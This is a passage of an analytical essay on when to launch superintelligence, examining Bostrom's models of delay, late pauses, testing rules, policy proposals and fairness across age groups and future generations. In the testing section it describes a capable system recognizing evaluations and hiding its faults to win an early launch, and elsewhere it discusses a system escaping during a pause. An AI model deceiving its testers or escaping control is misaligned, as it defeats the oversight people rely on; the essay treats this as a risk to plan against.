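Extrapolating death rates can't show whether a new kind of medicine could do better. Olshansky and his co-authors wrote that their limits "are not brick walls". The ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey objected that they had shown only that large gains need a breakthrough, and had then called such breakthroughs implausible in their title without giving a reason. His objection seems right. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, and he said the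 paper changed nothing about the bet. Both men had always agreed that Austad would need a breakthrough against ageing to win.

Laboratory results give some grounds for hope. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts, and Olshansky himself describes ageing as "inherently modifiable". But results in worms may not carry over to people, and he also told Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that efforts to slow ageing have so far failed. One prominent proposal is cellular reprogramming, which would turn adult cells partway back to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that this or any other leading proposal can hold back ageing without harmful side effects. A superintelligence might solve that problem, but nobody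 can yet say how likely this is, and the 1,400-year figure rests on the assumption that it would.

### If death rates fall before the launch

The demographic evidence also bears on what people lose by waiting, since a delay costs them less if ordinary medicine might save them anyway.

Bostrom tests this by supposing that the death rate falls before launch to the level he expects after it. He uses a more detailed model in which safety work goes very fast for the first 1.3 years after superintelligence becomes available, then slows to 5% a year for the next five years and 2% after that. The table gives his best delays if superintelligence is available today.

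| Yearly death rate while waiting | Discount rate | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Rises to 5% | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

At a starting risk of 20% and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 1.3 years whether or not AI nearly abolishes death. By then, the risk has fallen to about 10%, and another year of work would lower it by only half a percentage point. In the model, life after launch is also twice as good, so an impatient person would rather take the remaining risk than wait another year. With the lower discount rate, the best delay is about five years.

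Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the time superintelligence becomes possible. AI just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a war, whereas new medicines would still have to go through trials.

He does allow that a breakthrough against ageing could change the timing a great deal, even before it arrived. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for a much safer launch would then mean five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, so slightly fewer people would die than in ten years at the present rate.

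Smaller medical improvements can also justify a longer delay. If ordinary medicine cured the major fatal diseases at once, so that people had 60 years left on average without superintelligence, the best delay in the worked case would rise from eight months to about four years.

### Saving the living by other routes

The commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom treats the most reasonable alternative to superintelligence as a mere "sensitivity check". Bostrom works out what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely they are to fall over the next 20 to 40 years. Without that estimate, he in effect assumes in his main tables that death rates won't fall without superintelligence. Bostrom replied in general terms, without numbers, and DaystarEld said a numerical forecast would be welcome.

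In the worked case, waiting five years to see whether medicine achieves a breakthrough is better than launching after eight months if the chance of the breakthrough is above roughly 30%. The breakthrough would cut the death rate by 90% five years from now, without superintelligence. If people launched after eight months, as the basic model recommends, they would live 1,121 years on average. If they waited and the breakthrough came, they would do best to launch after about 24 years, and would live 1,181 years on average. If it didn't come, they would launch at once and live 1,094 years on average.

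Few researchers would put the chance that high for the next five years, so the omission does not overturn Bostrom's result at the death rate he uses. At the more realistic death rates tested earlier, though, the best delay is already seven years or more, so waiting five years to see whether life extension arrives requires no extra delay.

Another commenter argued that AI that is neither fully general nor autonomous can provide many of the benefits. Biologists already use such tools, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. But Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and his tenfold speed-up depends on AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments. If he is right, narrower AI would bring only part of the gain. It would also bring much less of the risk, so the tradeoff may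 be worthwhile for anyone young enough to wait.

Several commenters proposed preserving people after death. In cryonics, technicians cool a body or brain to very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Chemical fixation of the brain is an alternative. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning supports cryonics, since a small chance of a very long life is better than certain death, and that a failed preservation kills nobody else.

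Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods have been good enough for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

In the worked case, if everyone who died before launch had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay would grow from eight months to about seven years. If only 1% of people chose cryonic preservation, with the same chance of revival, the best delay would grow by about two weeks. Cryonics could therefore be an excellent choice for one person and still make almost no difference to when humanity should launch.

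Bostrom prefers medicine that slows ageing because people would accept it more readily, although high prices could keep it from most of the world. Progress on such medicine has been slow, and he suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible, so that medical researchers would have the most capable AI to work with during it.

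## Why a short late pause can beat a long early one

In Bostrom's basic model, a year of waiting cuts the risk by the same share whenever it comes. Bostrom thinks real safety research would progress less evenly. Today's researchers are trying to make a system safe before anyone has built it. They can study weaker systems and develop methods that might carry over, but they don't know what the final algorithms will be. Once the system exists, they can run it in a confined setting, look for the ways it fails and use it for safety research. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

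### Building, then holding back

His two-stage model divides the time before launch into a building stage, which ends when developers could first put superintelligence into full use, and a pause, which lasts as long as they choose. During the building stage, safety progress is 5% or 10% a year. During the pause it follows a schedule. This is one version, for a system that would carry a 20% risk if developers launched it as soon as it was ready:

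| Part of the pause | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 10% | 6.2% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The argument for pausing late is that the first 16 months of a pause begun once the system exists nearly halve the risk. Researchers working before then would reduce the risk by 10% a year, so they would need about six years to do the same, and people would go on dying in the meantime.

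Suppose that the risk today is 20% and the building stage takes five years, with progress of 10% a year. The risk is 11.8% when the system is ready. The best pause is then 3.6 months, which brings it down to 8.2%. Another year would bring it to about 6.2%, but in the model those two percentage points are not worth a year of deaths and of postponed better life. (The model includes the 2.5% death rate, the 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch and mild risk aversion.)

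Bostrom then lets the planner shorten the building stage as well. In the same case, the best plan is to reach superintelligence immediately and then pause for 16 months. The planner accepts a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2% to launch 1.3 years from now instead of 5.3.

Nobody can skip five years of engineering, and Bostrom expects the building stage to be hard to lengthen or shorten much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He still favors building quickly and pausing late, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

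The next table gives the best launch date, in years from now, and the risk at launch. The last column is for the case with no burst, where safety progress stays at 10% a year. The risks in the two middle columns are new calculations using Bostrom's method.

| Risk today | Building takes five years | Building can be shortened | No burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 years, at 8.2% | 1.3 years, at 10.5% | 1.1 years, at 17.9% |
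| 50% | 6.3 years, at 15.4% | 4.1 years, at 19.5% | 8.4 years, at 20.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 years, at 20.6% | 8.0 years, at 20.6% | 12.5 years, at 21.4% |

In the 50% row, the burst halves the wait and leaves the risk at launch about the same. In the 20% row it barely moves the date, since a planner without any burst would also want to launch in about a year. That early date results from the model's assumptions about the harm of waiting, including an unrealistically high death rate. If people die at today's rate of 0.75% a year, and every year of life counts equally, with no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, the best launch date in the 20% case is about six and a half years away, whether or not anyone shortens the building stage. A late pause of about 18 months is still worthwhile after that correction, but rushing to reach it gains nothing.

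The pause lengths are also less reliable than their decimals suggest. Bostrom calculates the best pause for each combination of eight schedules and seven starting risks, and pausing is best in 44 of the 56 cases. In 32 of those 44, the best pause ends at exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. Changing those points would change the pauses.

### Is there really a burst?

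Bostrom argues for the burst but offers no measurements of it. A finished system could plausibly help with research, since today's systems already do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them as beginning to automate more of their own development.

But that work is about making AI more capable. The same help could make AI safer only if developers directed it to safety, and a company in a race has obvious reasons to direct it to capabilities instead. Anthropic proposes that companies report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies divide their computing power. The figures on computing power could help outsiders see whether a pause was producing any safety research.

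The two stages may also be less distinct than in the model. If superintelligence arrives through a series of gradually better systems, researchers are already studying systems similar to the final one. Part of the burst would then happen before the pause, leaving less of it for the pause itself.

A stranger assumption is that the burst is equally large however short the building stage was. In the 16-month plan, researchers receive a superintelligence today, without the five years they would have spent developing tests and monitoring for it, yet they reduce the risk just as fast. Researchers without that preparation would probably learn less.

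The model also assumes that the finished system poses no danger in the laboratory before launch. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, describes the incident behind the essay as the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident happened without anyone deciding to launch a superintelligence. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of AIs, with similarly bad goals, "could have caused catastrophic damage". In the 16-month plan, the pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10.5%, so a chance of about 11% that the system escaped and killed everyone during the pause would cancel the gain.

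### A rule instead of a date

Unlike in the models discussed so far, the planner in Bostrom's most elaborate model doesn't know how risky the system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and researchers have to learn which by testing. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk at that moment.

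If the system is available today, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. (These estimates are new calculations from his testing rule.) The planner then launches or keeps working, and decides again after more progress and more tests. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to evidence, so nobody can know the launch date in advance.

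Suppose that safety progress slows to 5% a year after the burst. Under the best rule, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Across all seven possibilities, the average wait is 5.1 years and the risk at launch is 20.6%. With the best fixed date, the wait would be 3.9 years and the risk 22.9%.

Testing can shorten the wait before launch. If progress after the burst is 10% a year, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves the planner about 3% better off in this case and nearly 4% in the previous one. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to how rare and crude the tests in his model are.

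All of this depends on reliable tests. A capable system might recognize that it was being tested and behave well until launch. Suppose it hid its faults in three quarters of the tests it would otherwise have failed. Passing the first test should then lower the planner's estimate only from 40% to 37%, but a planner who trusted the test would lower it to 24%. Each further pass would add to the false confidence. Because the rule allows an early launch when the results look good, a system that deceived its testers would get the shortest pause, and a fixed waiting period might be safer.

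Evidence about real systems is also rarely a clear pass or fail. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research, which is easier to observe than hidden goals. METR, the independent evaluator that wrote it, had a high level of access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them. A government trying to follow an evidence-based rule would need to see more of that evidence than the public can.

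### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several are reasons against pausing early. If a pause comes too soon and nothing bad happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while large training runs are on hold, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

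He also worries that a pause might never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water, but not quite yet. Each time the launch date arrived, they could put it off again. Even if nobody procrastinated, the people with power over the decision might always be healthy enough to want to wait another few decades, and by then another healthy group would have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might delay indefinitely.

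How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead for safety. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which might cover a pause of 3.6 months but hardly one of 16. Downes quotes Anthropic as arguing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without leading to wider deliberation.

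A national moratorium could last longer, but it would also be more likely to continue after it was no longer needed, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI. An exemption for national security could also push the work towards the military. Governments could instead allow a launch once a system met safety standards, which is close to the rule in the testing model, but Bostrom doubts that they could define the standards precisely enough.

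An international ban with good inspections could address the military loophole. But a ban that worked everywhere would stop development everywhere, and it might become permanent. Enforcing it could also require a worrying amount of power over everyone. A weak ban would leave development to the countries least willing to cooperate.

### The case for stopping early

Supporters of an early halt can reply that a late pause would come when stopping is hardest, because the system works, it is worth an enormous amount of money, and rivals are a few months behind. One commenter on Bostrom's paper called his plan "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the car-racing film, comparing it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom hopes that company leaders and policymakers will by then be more focused on making sound decisions about deployment. But he also believes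 that competition makes the building stage hard to slow, and it is difficult to see why that competition would ease just before deployment.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom more deeply, about the model's inputs. They think superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom. If the risk starts at 99%, the system is available today, and safety progress is 5% a year after the burst, Bostrom's model gives a best pause of 6.3 years and a launch at a risk of about 40%. But someone who thinks doom is almost certain has no reason to believe that six years of work would more than halve the risk. If there is no burst and safety progress is only 0.1% a year, the best pause in his model becomes 335 years, so his own method would support something close to a permanent ban.

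They also propose a different route to an eventual launch, which according to Bostrom is to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. They rely on better researchers, while he relies on access to the finished system. Those researchers would first have to be born and grow up, so most people who are old today would die before any launch. Another commenter, who thinks a coordinated pause is difficult but feasible, doubted that the world could keep projects such as human enhancement on course for decades without some other catastrophe.

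### What is on the table in late 2026

The proposal closest to theirs in American politics is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and make it US policy to seek similar bans abroad. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

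This bill would make a late pause impossible, because the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and researchers could never keep a finished system to study. In Bostrom's models, never launching is best for people now alive only when the risk is high and research can do almost nothing to reduce it.

Even so, the sponsors appeal to people now alive. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote Casar's warning that superintelligence could put at risk the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans", and his call for Democrats to stand with working people. Some of the bill's supporters hold the pessimistic beliefs that would justify it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself,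 who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. But Scholz supports a ban "for the foreseeable future" rather than the permanent one in the bill.

The bill had not become law by early December. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The White House has taken a much milder approach with its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could supply the evidence that a launch rule needs, but hiring them doesn't oblige a company to wait for good results before launching.

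AI companies have begun to talk about slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that they must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Like Bostrom, he points to people who are ill now and might be cured. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that leaders of other large AI companies added their support for a slowdown.

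In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He instead proposes laws that would require outside evaluators inside the companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

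Whether slowing down now goes against "swift to harbor" depends on how close the decisive AI system is. If today's systems already resemble it, researchers have much of the access that Bostrom expects them to gain later, and a slowdown in 2026 is a late one. If the decisive system is many years away and works differently, a slowdown in 2026 is an early one, with greater downsides.

The proposal most like Bostrom's testing rule comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes it as a set of common limits on model capability. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,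 welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss this way. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model considerably more capable without getting closer to a limit based on loss.

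## Old people, young people and grandchildren not yet born

A launch date that gives people now alive the longest lives on average can still be wrong for most of them. If everyone waits ten years for a safer launch, an 80-year-old will probably die before it, while a 20-year-old will almost certainly live to see it.

### What each age group would choose

Bostrom accepts that the best date for a person depends on age, health and wealth, but he doesn't work out the dates. His basic timing formula can supply them if each age group gets its own mortality hazard. The table does this for the worked case, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. It uses a rough version of the death rates in rich countries: 5% a year at age 80, halving for every eight years younger, but never below 0.07%. (The age-by-age figures here and below are new calculations, not Bostrom's.)

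| Age now | Chance of dying this year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 25 years | 1.5% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 17 years | 3.4% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 10 years | 7% |
| 65 | 1.4% | 3 years | 14% |
| 80 | 5% | None | 20% |

In this case everyone over about 73 should want an immediate launch. The median person in the world, who is a little over 30, should want to wait about 19 years. The best wait for the living population as a whole is much shorter, at seven to 11 years with realistic death rates. This is because the people who die during a wait are mostly old, and each of them loses as many years of rejuvenated life as a young person would.

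A ten-year wait also hurts the 80-year-old more than it helps the 20-year-old. It cuts the 80-year-old's chance of surviving to enjoy a successful launch from 80% to about 42%, while raising the 20-year-old's from 80% to about 92%.

The best delays for young and old people are closer together when people are impatient for a better life after launch. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay falls from 25 years to about five for the 20-year-old, and from ten years to about three for the 50-year-old.

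Illness, like old age, raises the risk of catastrophe a person should accept. A 35-year-old with a disease that kills a tenth of patients each year should accept a probability of up to 48%, whereas a healthy 35-year-old should accept no more than about 3%.

On poverty, Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard now have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. The earlier results for different improvements in quality of life can be read as describing different people. At a starting risk of 50%, a wait of 11.3 years suits someone whose life would be no better after launch, while 4.1 years suits someone whose life would be ten times as good. This assumes that the abundance would reach the poor.

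He adds that the poor tend to die sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, which he finds narrows the gap in average remaining years of life but doesn't close it. The choice of date, however, depends on what share of people die during the wait, and that share is often lower in young populations. Japan has a higher yearly death rate than Bangladesh because its people are so much older. So the case for speed on behalf of the poor rests more on how bad their lives are now than on how soon they will die.

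### Other estimates, and what people say they want

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, by a pseudonymous writer born in 2001, is one of the few published sources of estimates by age. The writer simulated American lives using official death rates, a forecast with a median date of 2034 for human-level AI, and personal guesses about the danger. The simulation gave the writer a 10% chance of dying before such AI arrives, a 35% chance of dying because of it, and a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved. In the remaining cases, the writer survived the arrival of AI but died of something else. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were being killed by AI and seeing ageing solved. When the simulation assumed a later arrival and a risk falling from 15% to 1% by 2060, AI killed only 1% to 4% of most age groups, and dying too early became a much bigger worry.

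The simulation doesn't produce a preferred date, but the writer argues that even most purely selfish people should not try to speed AI up, because they can do more for their own survival by working on AI safety or living healthily. That seems right for young people, given the writer's pessimistic numbers. It is less convincing for an 80-year-old, because healthy living can add only a little time at that age.

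The anonymous narrator of another online essay, *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), wants human-level AI to arrive at the last moment that would still save the narrator and people close to them. If everyone reasoned this way, the essay argues, society would have to negotiate a cut-off between those who live indefinitely and those left behind, and nothing could fairly compensate the second group. Those left behind might try to build AI on their own, but they would probably lack the resources. The essay also suggests that the conflict might stay quiet, since a delay only changes people's odds and nobody knows exactly who will lose.

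If people followed the interests that Bostrom's model assigns them, old people would be less likely than young people to want AI slowed. Polls conflict on whether they are. In a May 2026 YouGov survey (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Only 2% of all respondents thought it was moving too slowly. But in a December 2025 poll for Fox News, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to support a slower pace.

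These polls are weak evidence about what people would choose if they believed in the trade. YouGov's other questions were about jobs and economic gains, and a retired person who has never heard of rejuvenation medicine has no reason to want AI sooner for its sake. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may not match people's narrow interests. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, they care about others, and some may adjust their answers to sound respectable. Fear of losing jobs gives poorer people a further reason to distrust a quick launch. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were at least somewhat worried about AI taking jobs their families rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

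### Who counts as badly off

Bostrom argues that fairness is a reason to launch sooner. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits that go to the worse off. In the formal version, which Adler sets out in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, a planner applies a function that flattens as well-being rises to each person's lifetime well-being, then adds up the results. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, and an early launch is better for them, a prioritarian should launch earlier than someone who weighs everybody equally.

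Prioritarianism differs from the risk aversion in Bostrom's models, where an extra year is worth more to a person with a short life because that person gets more out of it. Bostrom gives the example of giving someone a hundred dollars. A poor person usually benefits more from the money than a rich one, but a rich person stranded without cash for a taxi might benefit just as much. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

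Whether the argument works for old people depends on how lifespan affects who is badly off. Bostrom considers four measures:

| Measure | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years a person has left | The old | Earlier |
| Years a person has already had | The young | Later |
| Total expected lifespan | In rich countries, mostly people nearer 80 | Earlier |
| Whether a person has had about 70 years (the "full cup") | People under 70 | Much later |

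In rich countries, Bostrom expects total lifespan to be shortest for people now around 80. A child born today may gain from many decades of medical progress, while someone aged 100 has already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries, where more babies die, he finds the pattern unclear.

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. But both would die at the same age without the medicine, so the example gives no guidance about choosing between someone who would otherwise die at 20 and someone who would otherwise die at 80, which is closer to the choice about AI.

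On the full-cup view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far longer than that does not make a person much better off. This would remove much of the benefit of a launch, leaving mainly the improvement in quality of life. An early launch would also risk years that young people still need, while old people would have little to lose. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

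He thinks the view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. If medicine removed those, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70. Even in present conditions, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their relatives and other decision-makers underestimated how reluctant they were. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to trade time for health.

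That is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the person living it, but it does not settle whether a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old have equal claims on help. One can believe that an old person's life is precious and still think it fairer to save someone who has lived far fewer years. Health economists call this idea "fair innings", and Bostrom notes that it differs from the full cup. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500.

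The fair innings idea is a serious problem for his prioritarian argument, because economists who apply prioritarianism to saving lives have mostly used it to favour the young. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) show that applying prioritarian weights to whole lifetimes gives the idea a basis in economic theory. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes their definition: if one policy would give a younger person the same gain in expected lifetime well-being as another would give an otherwise identical older person, society does better to choose the policy that helps the younger person. Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler also count the young among the worst off when well-being is judged over a lifetime.

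The two sides disagree because they measure different things. Bostrom's third measure uses the lifespan people can expect if nobody builds superintelligence, and by that standard a healthy 20-year-old is fortunate. But if launching it kills that person next year, they will have lived only 21 years. Judged by how lives turn out, the young victims of a catastrophe are among the worst off, and a prioritarian should give extra weight to protecting them.

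The size of the effect depends on how the value of a life rises with its length. Suppose that a successful launch would give anyone another 1,400 years, and that the value of a life rises with the logarithm of its length, which gives fairly strong priority to short lives. Dying at 20 is then about 1.5 times as great a loss as dying at 80. That would favour a later launch, but the deaths of old people would still matter.

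Poverty may matter less than Bostrom supposes, too. In a simulation based on American survival rates and incomes, Adler and colleagues found that giving moderate priority to the worse off favored saving the young, but the value of saving a life didn't depend on income. This is plausibly because a rich person gains more well-being from an extra year, which offsets the extra weight given to a poor person's gains. That offset might disappear after a successful launch if abundance made everyone's extra years equally good. The prioritarian argument for speed would then still hold for the poor, even though it fails for the old on a lifetime view.

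### Love in both directions

People also care about one another across generations. A grandmother who would gain from an immediate launch might prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom points out that a grandchild who would gain from waiting might likewise want to hurry for her sake. He suggests that these concerns are "roughly a wash", but offers no data.

Adding up everyone's concern for their relatives gives each person extra weight according to how many people love them and how much. These concerns cancel out if the old and the young receive equal amounts of love. In a family where every couple has two children, a grandmother has two children and four grandchildren who might care about her. Each grandchild has two parents and four grandparents, if all are alive. Both totals are six, so Bostrom's guess looks reasonable.

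If every couple has only one child, however, the grandmother has one child and one grandchild, while the grandchild still has two parents and four grandparents. Falling birth rates therefore shift weight towards the young, which favours a later launch. The deaths of grandparents partly offset this. The strength of feeling may also differ, since many parents would die for a child but would be horrified if the child offered to die for them.

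Even when people's concerns for older and younger relatives cancel out in total, they change what individuals want. In the worked case, an 80-year-old who cared about each of her four 20-year-old grandchildren as much as herself would wait about six years instead of launching at once. A 20-year-old who cared equally about himself and his one 80-year-old grandmother would launch within a few months instead of waiting about 25 years. His preferred date moves so far because his grandmother's danger is much more urgent than his own. Concern for family could therefore reduce the conflict between age groups without changing the average preferred date.

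Wanting to save elderly relatives can also leave people with an impossible deadline. One commenter on *Saying the quiet part out loud* had a 95-year-old grandfather. Anyone determined to save a relative that old would have to want superintelligence almost immediately, whatever the risk to the rest of the family.

The larger gap in Bostrom's argument is that it covers only people already alive. Haggstrom objects that it leaves out his own concern for future generations. That concern cannot be cancelled out by concern in return. A woman of 60 may care deeply about grandchildren she hopes to have, but they do not yet exist to care about her. Including people's feelings for the unborn therefore strengthens the case for delay.

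### Adding people not yet born

A simple extension of Bostrom's model shows how much difference counting people not yet born could make. The extension is new and does not come from his paper.

Suppose that births and deaths balance at his rate of 2.5% a year, so that the population stays constant. Everyone born within H years from now counts as much as anyone alive today. If the living population is 1, the people who could benefit from a launch at time t are the 1 then alive, plus the m0(H − t) who are due to be born before the horizon. During the next year a share m0 of the living will die. A year's delay therefore costs this share of everyone who could benefit:

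s = m0/(1 + m0(H − t))

With a 50-year horizon, the share is about 1.1% at the start, compared with 2.5% when only the living count. The number of deaths in a year is the same, but a catastrophe would now take life from a much larger group. Waiting pays until the reduction in risk no longer makes up for those deaths, which happens when r p = s(1 − p). In the worked case, the results are:

| Who counts | Share lost in the first year of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
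|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% | 5 months | 19% |
| Also everyone born within 20 years | 1.7% | 3.2 years | 14% |
| Also everyone born within 50 years | 1.1% | 6.4 years | 10% |
| Also everyone born within 100 years | 0.7% | 10 years | 7% |

(The first figure is 5 months rather than the earlier 8 because this version leaves out the years people live before launch.)

Adding two more generations thus lengthens the best delay from months to years. Further generations have a smaller effect. Doubling the horizon from 50 years to 100 adds less than four years to the delay, and even a horizon of 1,000 years gives a best delay of only about 29 years, since by then research has cut the risk to below 1%. With no horizon, the share lost in a year falls to zero, so something else, such as other threats to humanity, has to limit the delay.

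If a planner moved the horizon forward each year, so that it always covered the next 50 years of births, they would wait about seven years instead of 6.4.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that each birth a catastrophe prevents is as great a loss as a death. Another is that people keep having children at the same rate after a successful launch, even though they then live for centuries. A third is that the death and birth rates are both 2.5%, which is too high for the next few decades.

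With more realistic figures of 63 million deaths and 135 million births a year, and the same starting risk and safety progress, the best delay is about 11 years counting only people alive today, 12 years with a 20-year horizon and 15 years with a 50-year one. Correcting the death rate therefore changes the best delay more here than counting two further generations does.

The illustration fails on a strict person-affecting view. On that view, preventing a birth is no loss, and a safer launch does not benefit particular future children, because the launch date affects which children are born. The only unborn people who clearly count are those already conceived, so the horizon shrinks to about the length of a pregnancy, and counting them hardly changes the launch date.

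A middle position holds that children count once they are born, but that it is no loss if they never are. In the worked case, if a planner wants as few people as possible to die before or during the launch, including children born in the meantime, the best delay falls from five months to zero. This is because children born during the wait replace people who have died, adding to the number who could die in the launch. The longer delays in the table come entirely from treating prevented births as losses.

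### Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy

People who don't want to put a value on prevented births can instead ask how much they would sacrifice for later generations. The commenter on Bostrom's post, mentioned earlier, found the best launch date for the living and then postponed it until their life expectancy had dropped by 10%. In the worked case, this lengthened the wait from eight months to 11 years.

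People's life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, still about 25 times the 40 years they would have without superintelligence. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Across all the cases in Bostrom's basic table, giving up the same 10% of life expectancy lengthened the delay by at least four years, and often by ten to 20, so launching at once was no longer recommended in any of them.

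The commenter also tried giving up half of life expectancy. Every delay was then at least 28 years, but people could still expect more than 550 years of life if the starting risk was 20% or less. In the worked case, the wait would be about 38 years and the risk at launch about 0.4%. Giving up the first tenth of life expectancy therefore lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points, while giving up the next four-tenths lowers it by only about six more. Someone who wanted to help later generations without an unreasonable sacrifice would probably stop well short of half.

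The method is crude, as the commenter acknowledges. It fixes the size of the sacrifice in advance, regardless of whether later generations gain enough to justify it. If safety research makes no progress, people give up a tenth of their life expectancy without reducing the risk.

An average loss of a tenth also obscures the conflict between age groups. At the age-specific death rates given earlier, an 11-year wait would cut an 80-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch by more than half, while raising a 20-year-old's from about 81% to 93%.

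## Counting every future generation

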